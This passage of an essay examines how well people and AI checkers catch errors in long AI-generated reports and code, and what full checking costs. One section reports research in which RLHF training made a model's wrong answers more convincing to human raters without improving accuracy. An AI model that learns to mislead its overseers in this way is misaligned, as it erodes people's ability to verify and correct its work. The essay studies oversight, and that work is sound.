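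Checking complex work often fails the second condition, because reviewers may not find out what they missed. A programmer who overlooks a bug may learn about it the same afternoon, when the program crashes, but a referee who overlooks a flaw in a paper may never hear of it, or may hear years later, when nobody remembers who reviewed the paper. With a long argument, it may also be unclear which step was wrong. Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein recount the case of an early twentieth-century physician who thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true. A referee who approves a flawed paper and then sees colleagues cite it may be similarly reassured.

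Even clear feedback does not always reduce confidence. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right, partly because it often depends on whether the information is consistent rather than on its quality. A long answer that repeats a weak point consistently could therefore convince a reader more than it should.

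Their paper is about judgments that come to mind quickly, whereas a checker who works through each step is reasoning deliberately. But nobody can examine every sentence of a long report with equal care, so checkers rely on intuition to choose which sentences to look at more closely.

### Missing premises

That intuition has nothing to react to when the flaw is an omission, because there is no suspicious sentence to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared omissions with other flaws in an experiment with 800 American crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks. Each participant saw an image, a brief description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They first had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

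The researchers started with chains of reasoning that they had checked for flaws. They left some unchanged and altered the rest in one of three ways. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description. They also varied whether the verdict agreed with the benchmark the situations came from.

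| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | When the verdict matched the benchmark | When it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Some people report an error in any chain, so the rates for flawed reasoning should be compared with the 15.5% rate for clean reasoning. An omission raised the rate by about 24 percentage points, a contradiction by 54 and a hallucination by 51. Participants also often reported an error in clean reasoning when its verdict was wrong according to the benchmark (last column), so they seem to have been reacting partly to the verdict.

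Participants who missed a flaw in the model's reasoning trusted the model about as much as those who read reasoning without flaws (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed a flaw rated their trust at 1.99. Confident wording made participants less likely to report errors (40.5%, compared with 50.4% for hedged wording).

Park and colleagues then gave the same task to six AI models, three closed commercial ones, such as GPT-5.2, and three small open ones. The models caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations. Repeating the test five times on a smaller set of chains helped little, as 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five attempts. The wording of the instructions mattered more, with detection of omissions rising from 31% with a general question to 79% when the instructions listed the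 types of error to look for, with no increase in false alarms. Instructions that focused on omissions alone raised detection to 90%, but the model also found fault with half of the clean chains.

The participants were not specialists, and moral reasoning about a photograph is very different from hydrology or number theory. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the deleted premises may have seemed too obvious to state. A participant who mentally filled in such a premise and moved on had not necessarily made a mistake. Specialists may do better because they know what a complete argument in their field requires, as Weber's mathematicians did.

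That advantage is smaller when the omission is a fact or a source instead of a step, because the reasoning can still have no missing steps. In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison commented on OpenAI's system card for deep research. He wrote that a user can catch most hallucinations by checking the references, but can't easily spot "misinformation by omission", where the tool leaves out crucial details because its searches never found them.

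### What experts can see without reading everything

Experts also have ways to find errors that don't depend on length. Suppose a 20-page derivation concludes that an object dropped from height *h* takes √(2*g*/*h*) seconds to reach the ground, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A physicist can reject this without reading the derivation, because the formula gives units of "per second" instead of seconds. The formula also makes the time shrink towards zero as *h* grows, so a stone dropped from a tower would land sooner than one dropped from a table. The fraction is upside down, and the correct formula is √(2*h*/*g*).

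Known results work in the same way. If an argument implies something that specialists know to be false, at least one of its steps must be wrong, even if nobody has found it yet. An engineer could also expose the problem in the reservoir report just by asking how long the water would last for the 80,000 people who are supposed to pay for it, rather than by comparing 15 or 4,950 pairs of steps.

Kahneman and Klein describe experts who notice trouble very quickly. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Some physicians recognise that a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability to notice anomalies as a mark of real expertise. It depends on having seen many similar cases, so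 it should be weakest where a subject is new.

People do not always use a quick test when they have one. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. If it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the check takes a few seconds. Yet about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. In a 1971 study, even experienced methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes for experiments because they relied on intuition instead of rules they knew well.

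Plausibility tests also catch only errors that make the result implausible. Evans's figure of 69% for the iPhone's share in Japan was wrong, but it was a plausible number. Many errors in mathematics and physics also produce plausible results. If the derivation had ended with √(*h*/*g*), the formula would have passed both of the physicist's tests, because the units would have been right and a higher drop would have taken longer. Yet every answer it gave would have been about 29% too short.

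## Are errors in the output of reasoning models harder to see than human errors?

The faulty formula √(*h*/*g*) passed both of the physicist's tests because it looked right. If language models mostly make mistakes that look right, specialists will find a smaller share of them than of human mistakes. A direct test would give the same specialists human reports and AI reports with comparable errors, and count the errors they found in each. The *DeepFact* experiment, which produced the 60.8% figure, used only AI reports.

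### Specialists checking reports from their own fields

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would be checking. The researchers chose students over professors because senior researchers in pilot checks were often less alert to fine detail.

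Each specialist wrote six research questions. OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems, and a third built on the open model Qwen-32B, produced reports on them. The specialist then picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The test set has 15 reports, which implies five specialists.

They judged 621 claims, about 40 from each report. The sampling favoured claims central to a report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. The researchers already knew the answer for 143 of the claims, which were hidden among the rest. Of those, 23 were supported claims and 120 were errors the researchers had planted by altering sentences from the reports.

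The planted errors imitated mistakes in gathering, interpreting and generalising from evidence. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, the researchers swapped the names of two cited papers, so each got credit for the other's finding. They also changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a report on language learning, they changed perseverance from one of the factors associated with better listening scores to the primary factor.

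The paper gives no time limit per claim. The project took more than 400 expert-hours, and this first, unaided round took 65.5% of the expert time spent on the test set. If nearly all of the 400 hours went on that set, the specialists spent roughly 25 minutes on each claim. They knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence, but only 60.8% of their verdicts on the hidden claims were correct.

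### What the specialists' score means

A score of 60.8% on 143 claims is 87 correct verdicts. Because 120 of the claims were false, someone who marked them all "unsupported" without reading them would have scored 84%, while marking them all "supported" would have scored 16%.

The specialists did worse than a person would by giving the same answer every time, but they did not know what share of the claims were supported. According to the benchmark's final labels, about 59% of the full batch of 621 claims were supported. A specialist who leaned towards accepting a claim when in doubt was following the odds for the batch, but this lowered her score on the hidden claims.

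The score counts verdicts on the supported claims as well as on the planted errors, so it gives only a range for the detection rate. If the specialists judged all 23 supported claims correctly, their other 64 correct verdicts were planted errors they caught, or 53% of the 120. If they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87 planted errors, or 73%. The true rate is probably nearer to 53%, because the researchers had picked supported claims that were narrow and matched their citations, which should have made them easy to confirm.

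After the experiment, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists the hidden claims and how they had made them. The specialists agreed with the intended verdict on 99.3% of the claims, whereas the mathematicians who had accepted the calculus proof rarely changed their minds. The specialists had missed errors they recognised once someone pointed them out, rather than applying a different standard.

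The specialists' detection rate of 53% to 73% in this experiment is well above the roughly 30% that the BMJ's reviewers achieved on papers by people. But the specialists judged one sentence at a time, so they knew where to look, while the BMJ's reviewers had to find the flaws in a whole paper. Researchers wrote the errors in both experiments, so neither shows how visible a model's own mistakes are.

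Even with the planted errors excluded, 27% of the reports' claims in the test set were unsupported, though the rate for a typical sentence must be lower because the sampling favored doubtful claims. One report said that positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment correlated strongly with students' engagement (*r* = 0.798, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), while anxiety reduced participation. The correlation was real, but the cited study had not separated positive emotions from negative ones. A reader who checked the source for the number would have found it there and might have stopped before noticing the error.

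### Does the explanation help?

A model usually explains its answer, and a good explanation should make a wrong answer easier to recognise. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a measure of it, v_bal.

First, a rater sees a question and a model's answer without an explanation, and says whether the answer is right. The researchers use these verdicts to sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater accepted it. They then calculate the share of each group that a rater judges correctly when the explanation is included, and take the average:

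v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

The labels stand for false positives, true negatives, false negatives and true positives. A score of 1 means raters who see the explanation always reach the correct verdict, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The figures in this table are invented:

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | Share |
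|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but accepted without the explanation (FP) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, and rejected without it (TN) | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Right, but rejected without it (FN) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right, and accepted without it (TP) | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |

Here v_bal is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. The rater caught six of the ten wrong answers without the explanations and only four with them. By simple accuracy, the explanations still seem to have helped, because most of the answers are right and the rater's correct verdicts rose from 86 to 88. Someone who accepted all 100 answers would be correct 90% of the time but would score only 0.5 on v_bal.

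Zhu and colleagues used 40 answers to competition mathematics problems to test 19 university students who had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them. They had up to four minutes per answer and no scratch paper. The students were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a gap of about four judgments out of 152 in each condition. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy, but the gap could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that explanations made them worse.

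Three small commercial AI models made the judgments in all the other experiments. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, although "moderate" is the more usual term. The tasks (school arithmetic, competition problems and multiple-choice questions) were also short. A reader can take in an explanation of that length in one sitting, but not a deep research report.

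### Training models on approval

Researchers were concerned about convincing errors before most reasoning models existed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The early models often avoided questions, while the later ones gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and the people checking the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which either the models made no mistakes or people could be relied on to spot them.

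In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) examined a possible cause of errors that are hard to see. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming tasks.

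Two years later, Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training and found a weaker version of this effect. One training stage uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. On school arithmetic, this stage raised Tulu's accuracy from 66% to 82%. It also made Tulu's errors harder to catch. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without seeing an explanation, they caught 72% with the explanation before this stage and 60% after it. For OLMo, this share fell from 61% to 57%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share for Tulu barely changed, from 29% to 30%.

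Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes cues that would have exposed the wrong ones. The training may also have corrected mistakes on easier questions and left those on harder ones, which would lower the detection rate even if the explanations were no more persuasive than before.

They then tried to improve explanations by rewriting them without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal prose and simpler prose all lowered v_bal on school arithmetic for every model they tested, by up to 0.08, and had small, mixed effects on the competition problems. Making the model sound unsure when its confidence was low helped little, and about as much as hedging every answer, because the models' confidence often did not show which answers were wrong. These results come from AI raters, and people may respond differently. Zhu and colleagues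 cite work by Runtao Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which more readable formats helped people find errors.

Two methods did raise v_bal, and both added information. In the first, used for mathematics, a model compares an explanation with other answers to the same question, then rewrites it to state any disagreements as explicit doubts. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08, but gave no consistent benefit on factual questions. For those, a stronger model judges each claim in the explanation, and the rewriting model adds a note beside every claim that the stronger model judged wrong or could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. The second method improves an explanation only because another model has already done some of the checking, and that model can make mistakes too.

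### Good writing as a lost signal

Readers who can't check everything often take bad writing as a warning. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would usually also write mathematics terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal".

The loss matters even to an editor who never confuses good writing with good mathematics, because bad writing helps her decide where to look for errors. Suppose a journal receives 100 proofs, 20 of which contain an error. Half of the flawed proofs are badly written, and so are a tenth of the sound ones. If the editor can have only 18 proofs read closely, she can choose the 18 badly written ones, which include 10 of the 20 flawed proofs. If all 100 are well written, she has to choose at random, and the same referees will receive an average of only 3.6 flawed proofs.

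In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis observes that programmers' mistakes have many causes, such as lapses of attention, overload and misunderstood requirements. A reviewer who thinks about the problem differently will probably notice many of these mistakes. A language model builds its code from probable continuations, so the code looks plausible even when it is faulty.

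Spinellis also argues that a programmer who wants to change unfamiliar code has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Someone who approves an AI system's change after it has passed the automatic tests can do so without understanding it, and may wrongly believe that she does understand it. He cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers.

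Reviewers of human-written code have the same problem, since they did not write it either. But a colleague who wrote a change by hand had to understand at least some of it, and can answer questions about why it works. When an AI system writes the change and a person approves it too quickly, perhaps nobody understands it.

Spinellis argues from psychology and does not measure how many faults reviewers miss. Some of the mistakes models make are also easier to expose than most human ones. If a report cites a paper that doesn't exist, anyone can find out by searching for the title, even without expertise. The swapped citations in the *DeepFact* experiment are harder to catch because both papers exist and are about the right subject.

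### Automation bias

A reader who trusts the system too much may not look for errors, even visible ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. According to research that Spinellis cites, people who receive automated recommendations are more likely to accept incorrect ones and less likely to notice problems that the machine did not flag. In code, they might accept an unnecessary duplicate of an existing routine or overlook a missing test.

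Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, argues that greater reliability can make the bias worse, because people who keep finding answers correct learn to stop checking. The essay is weak evidence, since it has no data of its own and its byline credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as well as Stein. But the idea fits the findings on rare targets, and the two effects could add up. A reader who expects few errors may check less often and also miss more when she does check.

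In the second round of the *DeepFact* experiment, an AI verifier gave a verdict on each hidden claim, with reasons, and the specialists could revise theirs. In 23 cases the specialist had been right and the verifier was wrong, and the specialist gave way in only 4 of them. In another 16 cases both had been wrong at first, and no specialist found the mistake on reviewing the claim. Agreement with the verifier may have reassured them, or these may have been the hardest claims. The specialists also had unusual reason to be sceptical, because the researchers had warned them that the verifier made mistakes.

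Anthis, Cha and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested how the number of errors people see affects their willingness to use a tool (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

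The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the examples, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. They may also have bid low because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

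People who saw the tool succeed nine times out of ten still bid cautiously, so these results don't suggest that a good record makes people trust a tool blindly. But the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how carefully people checked its work. The researchers also told participants which attempts had failed, whereas nobody tells the reader of a long report which parts are wrong.

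Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. The difference was small ($0.23 against $0.25) and not statistically significant. If the same holds for reports, a reader who finds an elementary mistake may not become much more suspicious of the difficult parts.

### Errors that change from one run to the next

A checker who knows a colleague's usual mistakes can look for them. That works with a language model only if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship programme and its collaborators, measured how consistent models' errors are by asking them each question at least 30 times.

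They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option nearly every time has mostly variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for errors with no consistent part.

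In tests on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could have explained this, since harder questions usually get longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again less consistent, but about as accurate.

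The study did not test whether readers notice the errors, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. But the result suggests that experience with a model may do little to help readers predict where its next long answer will go wrong. Kahneman and Klein's condition for trustworthy intuition, an environment with regular cues, would then be hard to meet. But asking the question again can reveal an error that changes between runs. A reader with only one answer can't see this variation, which may be why comparing several answers improved the explanations in mathematics.

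### Fewer errors, each harder to find

If a model makes *N* errors and checkers find a share *d* of them, *N*(1 − *d*) remain. Newer models generally make fewer errors on a given task, which lowers *N*, but the number that get past checkers also depends on *d*.

Zhu and colleagues' results for seven models show why both numbers matter. On all five tests, the more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal scores, mainly because raters caught fewer of their wrong answers. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% of the competition problems right and had the highest v_bal of the seven on that test.

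The table compares a small model, OLMo 2, with a much stronger one, DeepSeek-V3. The detection rates are ranges because Zhu and colleagues report separate rates for wrong answers that raters had accepted without the explanation and those they had rejected. The overall rate should lie roughly between the two. The last column multiplies the number of wrong answers by the share that raters missed.

| Test and model | v_bal | Wrong answers per 100 | Share caught with the explanation | Wrong answers missed per 100 |
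|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, OLMo 2 | 0.76 | 24.6 | 47–72% | 7–13 |
| School arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 4.1 | 7–26% | 3–4 |
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 | 0.65 | 43.7 | 48–84% | 7–23 |
| General knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 16.7 | 5–28% | 12–16 |

In arithmetic, the stronger model clearly left fewer undetected errors, even though each error was much harder to catch. In general knowledge, it made less than half as many errors, but the ranges overlap, so the number that raters missed could be higher or lower than for the weaker model.

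The stronger model's errors might be easier for a specialist to detect than these results suggest. The raters were small models and may not have known enough to correct its errors. Its remaining mistakes were probably on harder questions. It also made few mistakes in arithmetic, so its detection rate there is based on a small sample.

A lower detection rate can do only limited harm when checkers already miss most errors. If they miss 70%, as the BMJ's reviewers did, a model that makes 30% fewer errors cannot leave more of them undetected, even if the checkers find none. Where checkers find most errors, a model that makes far fewer can still leave readers worse off. If specialists used to find 90 of every 100 errors, and now find half of the 50 that a better model makes, they miss 25 instead of 10.

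## What does it cost to check a long answer in full?

The formula *N*(1 − *d*) applies only if somebody checks the whole answer, and for a long report that can take more than a working week. The verification cost (the time, money and expertise needed to establish whether an answer is correct) depends mainly on how many claims there are and how long each one takes. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, each with a chance *p* of being wrong, and a checker spends *t* minutes on each claim and finds a share *d* of the errors. Then:

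- checking every claim takes *nt* minutes
- the answer contains *np* errors on average
- *np*(1 − *d*) errors remain after the check
- if errors are independent, the chance that the answer had none to begin with is (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A specialist who needs 10 minutes per claim will take 50 hours to check a report with 300 claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the report will contain six errors on average. If she catches 60% of the errors and corrects every one she finds, an average of 2.4 will remain. The chance that the report is free of errors rises from about 0.2% (0.98³⁰⁰) before she checks it to only about 9% afterwards.

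These numbers are invented, although a detection rate of 60% is within the range that specialists achieved in the *DeepFact* experiment. Shorter reports take less time to check and are more likely to be free of errors, but the gains are modest. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) reports that answers from Asta, an AI research assistant, typically contain 74 to 78 in-text citations. If a report has 75 claims and the same error rate, checking it takes 12.5 hours, and the chance that it had no errors to begin with is 22%.

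The last formula depends heavily on the errors being independent. Errors often come in clusters, because one wrong figure can make every claim based on it wrong. With an average of six errors per report, 90% of reports could still be error-free if the other 10% had 60 errors each.

### A second checker

A second specialist doubles the checking time to 100 hours. If all the errors are equally hard to find and she works independently, she finds 60% of the 2.4 that remain and leaves about one. If she misses exactly the errors her colleague missed, all 2.4 remain after her 50 hours of checking.

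Two checkers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. The fourth column of this table assumes that three of the six errors are easy and three are hard. Each checker has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 30% chance of finding each hard one, so the average detection rate is still 60%.

| Checkers | Hours | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half hard | Errors left if everyone misses the same ones |
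|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

With the mixture of easy and hard errors, five specialists together miss about eight times as many errors as they would if all the errors were equally hard to find. Agreement between them would be poor evidence that the report is free of errors.

In their pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that the second checker often deferred to the first when her speciality differed slightly from the subject of the report. The two then agreed more often but were not right more often. Checkers' attention also declined over long sessions, so a person's detection rate on the first few claims is probably higher than it would be across all 300.

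### What checking has cost in practice

Ten minutes per claim is a guess, and the cost of real checks varies widely. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a cheap case. Three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. They had about nine candidate web pages for each claim. They made 5,856 judgments at about 390 yen each. At that price, one judgment on each of 300 claims would cost about 117,000 yen, less than $1,000.

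The *DeepFact* specialists had to find evidence in the technical literature themselves, and their checks cost several times as much. The project took about 400 hours and covered 944 claims, so the first round took roughly 17 to 25 minutes per claim, depending on how the hours were split between the project's parts. Three hundred such claims would take 85 to 125 hours and cost $2,550 to $3,750 at the specialists' average pay of about $30 an hour. The specialists' verdicts were right on only 60.8% of the hidden test claims.

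An average also hides the few claims that take hours. If 285 claims take five minutes each and the other 15 take two hours each, those 15 account for 30 of the 54 hours. A checker can't easily plan for this, because she may not know which claims are slow until she starts on them.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to grade AI models' work on tasks from 44 occupations, including whole documents such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. A professional needed 404 minutes on average ($361) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's attempt. The reviewers were judging whether the model's work was better than a professional's, so they did not necessarily check every claim in it.

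Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. She reviews the model's work and does the task herself if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task, and *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, and its work beat theirs 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 11% less than the 404 minutes the professional needs without the model.

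Newer models do better than GPT-5, but review time limits how much that helps. Even if a model instantly produced work that was always good enough, the professional would still spend 109 minutes on each review. She could work at most 3.7 times faster than before unless she reviewed less or faster.

Journal referees spend a similar amount of time on a paper. The BMJ's reviewers took just under two hours each, so three of them would spend less than six hours in total, about a ninth of the 50 hours in the example. They probably don't have time to check every citation. In a survey reported in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 reviewers named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations.

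When experts do take responsibility for a whole AI-assisted report, the time they spend is closer to that in the example. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes how 13 authors used an AI assistant to produce a report on climate change. They logged 46 hours and 33 minutes in the tool and went through 104 versions. The logged time doesn't measure checking alone, since most of it was probably spent writing and revising, and it leaves out any reading they did elsewhere.

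### What happened to code review

The best records of checking come from software, because companies log each step of the work. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on or approve before anyone merges the change into the program. If a merged change causes problems, someone can undo it, which programmers call a revert.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. The company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the increase may have had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is that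 AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

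The falling percentages understate the change because the company now handles far more pull requests. For every 100 it used to handle, 11 had no human review. It now handles 310, and about 99 of those have no human review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Yet the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because reverts should have risen if AI tools had added many changes that immediately crashed the product.

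But reviewers can miss more errors than before even if the revert rate stays flat. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty, and its staff later notice and revert five. The revert rate is 0.5%, and 15 faults remain. Now suppose it merges 3,000 changes with less careful review, so that 120 are faulty, and its staff notice and revert 15. The revert rate is still 0.5%, but 105 faults remain.

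In this example, the staff used to notice a quarter of the faults that got through and now notice an eighth. That could easily happen when people read less of the code, since the inattention that lets a fault through also makes them less likely to find it later. Even if the staff still noticed a quarter, and the rate of faults per change stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of faults left behind.

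At the same company, bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the AI-written code had more bugs or because developers finally had time to repair old ones. They also acknowledge that merge and revert rates don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

There are also signs that code written with AI gets little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI research code looked at AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the researchers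 weighted the results by contributor, so it may be due to a few very active contributors rather than a general reluctance to review AI-written code.

When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take more of their time. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). He and colleagues, however, found no increase in rounds.

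If companies kept up their human checks, we would expect much more code but only a little more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found roughly this pattern among more than 100,000 developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, but raised the number of releases (finished versions packaged for users) by only 30%. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the newest tools, autonomous agents, because these cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%.

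Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If code *x* and human effort *h* have equal weight at one stage, the output of that stage is:

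((*x*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

With *h* fixed at 1, doubling the code from 1 to 2 raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example. The human work between writing code and releasing it includes testing the product and working out what users want, as well as review, so these results don't show how much of the delay comes from checking.

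### Is checking easier than finding?

But checking a solution is often far easier than finding it. A person might have to try 23 primes to factor 8,051 by trial division, but given 83 × 97, they can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Computer scientists call information that makes such a check possible a certificate. When an answer comes with a short certificate, the answer's length and the hours spent finding it hardly affect how long the check takes.

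Some questions have one answer that is quick to check and another that isn't. If a model says that there is a flight to Tokyo for under $600, it can link to the booking page, but if it says that there isn't one, the reader has to repeat the search or trust that it was thorough. Research reports often make claims of this second kind, such as that no study has tested something, that a company was the first to do something, or that a list is complete. A reader could confirm every row of FutureSearch's incomplete product table without finding out that other rows were missing.

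There may be no shorter way to check a 200-step derivation than to read all of it. If the reader can test the result independently, such as by putting a solution back into the original equation, she can skip the steps. Otherwise she has to read them all, because one bad step can invalidate the conclusion.

A citation makes a claim easier to check, but the reader still has to find the right passage, and other sources may contradict it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, annotators had 10,011 different web pages available and relied on only 667 of them. Six AI models also judged the claims. When they received the deciding passage, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they had to pick it out from extracts of up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71.

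The *GDPval* figures support a weaker form of the objection. The professionals took about 27% as long to review a piece of work as to do it, so checking was faster, though by a factor of about four rather than a thousand. But GPT-5 had taken only about four and a half minutes to produce the work they were checking. A person can check work faster than they could do it and still take much longer than the machine took to produce it, so unchecked work piles up.

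*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns against treating that difference as fixed or estimating it from an answer's length. The time a check takes also depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence exists and how much the researcher knows. More capable models can help with checking, but they may also produce more interconnected material to check.

### When to stop checking

Someone who can't afford to check everything can still decide which checks are worth making. A check is worth its cost if that cost is lower than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

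*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the check, *q* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *L* is the loss if the error stays in. Suppose the specialist's time is worth $60 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs $10. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the check has a 60% chance of revealing the error, the check is worthwhile when the error would cost more than about $830.

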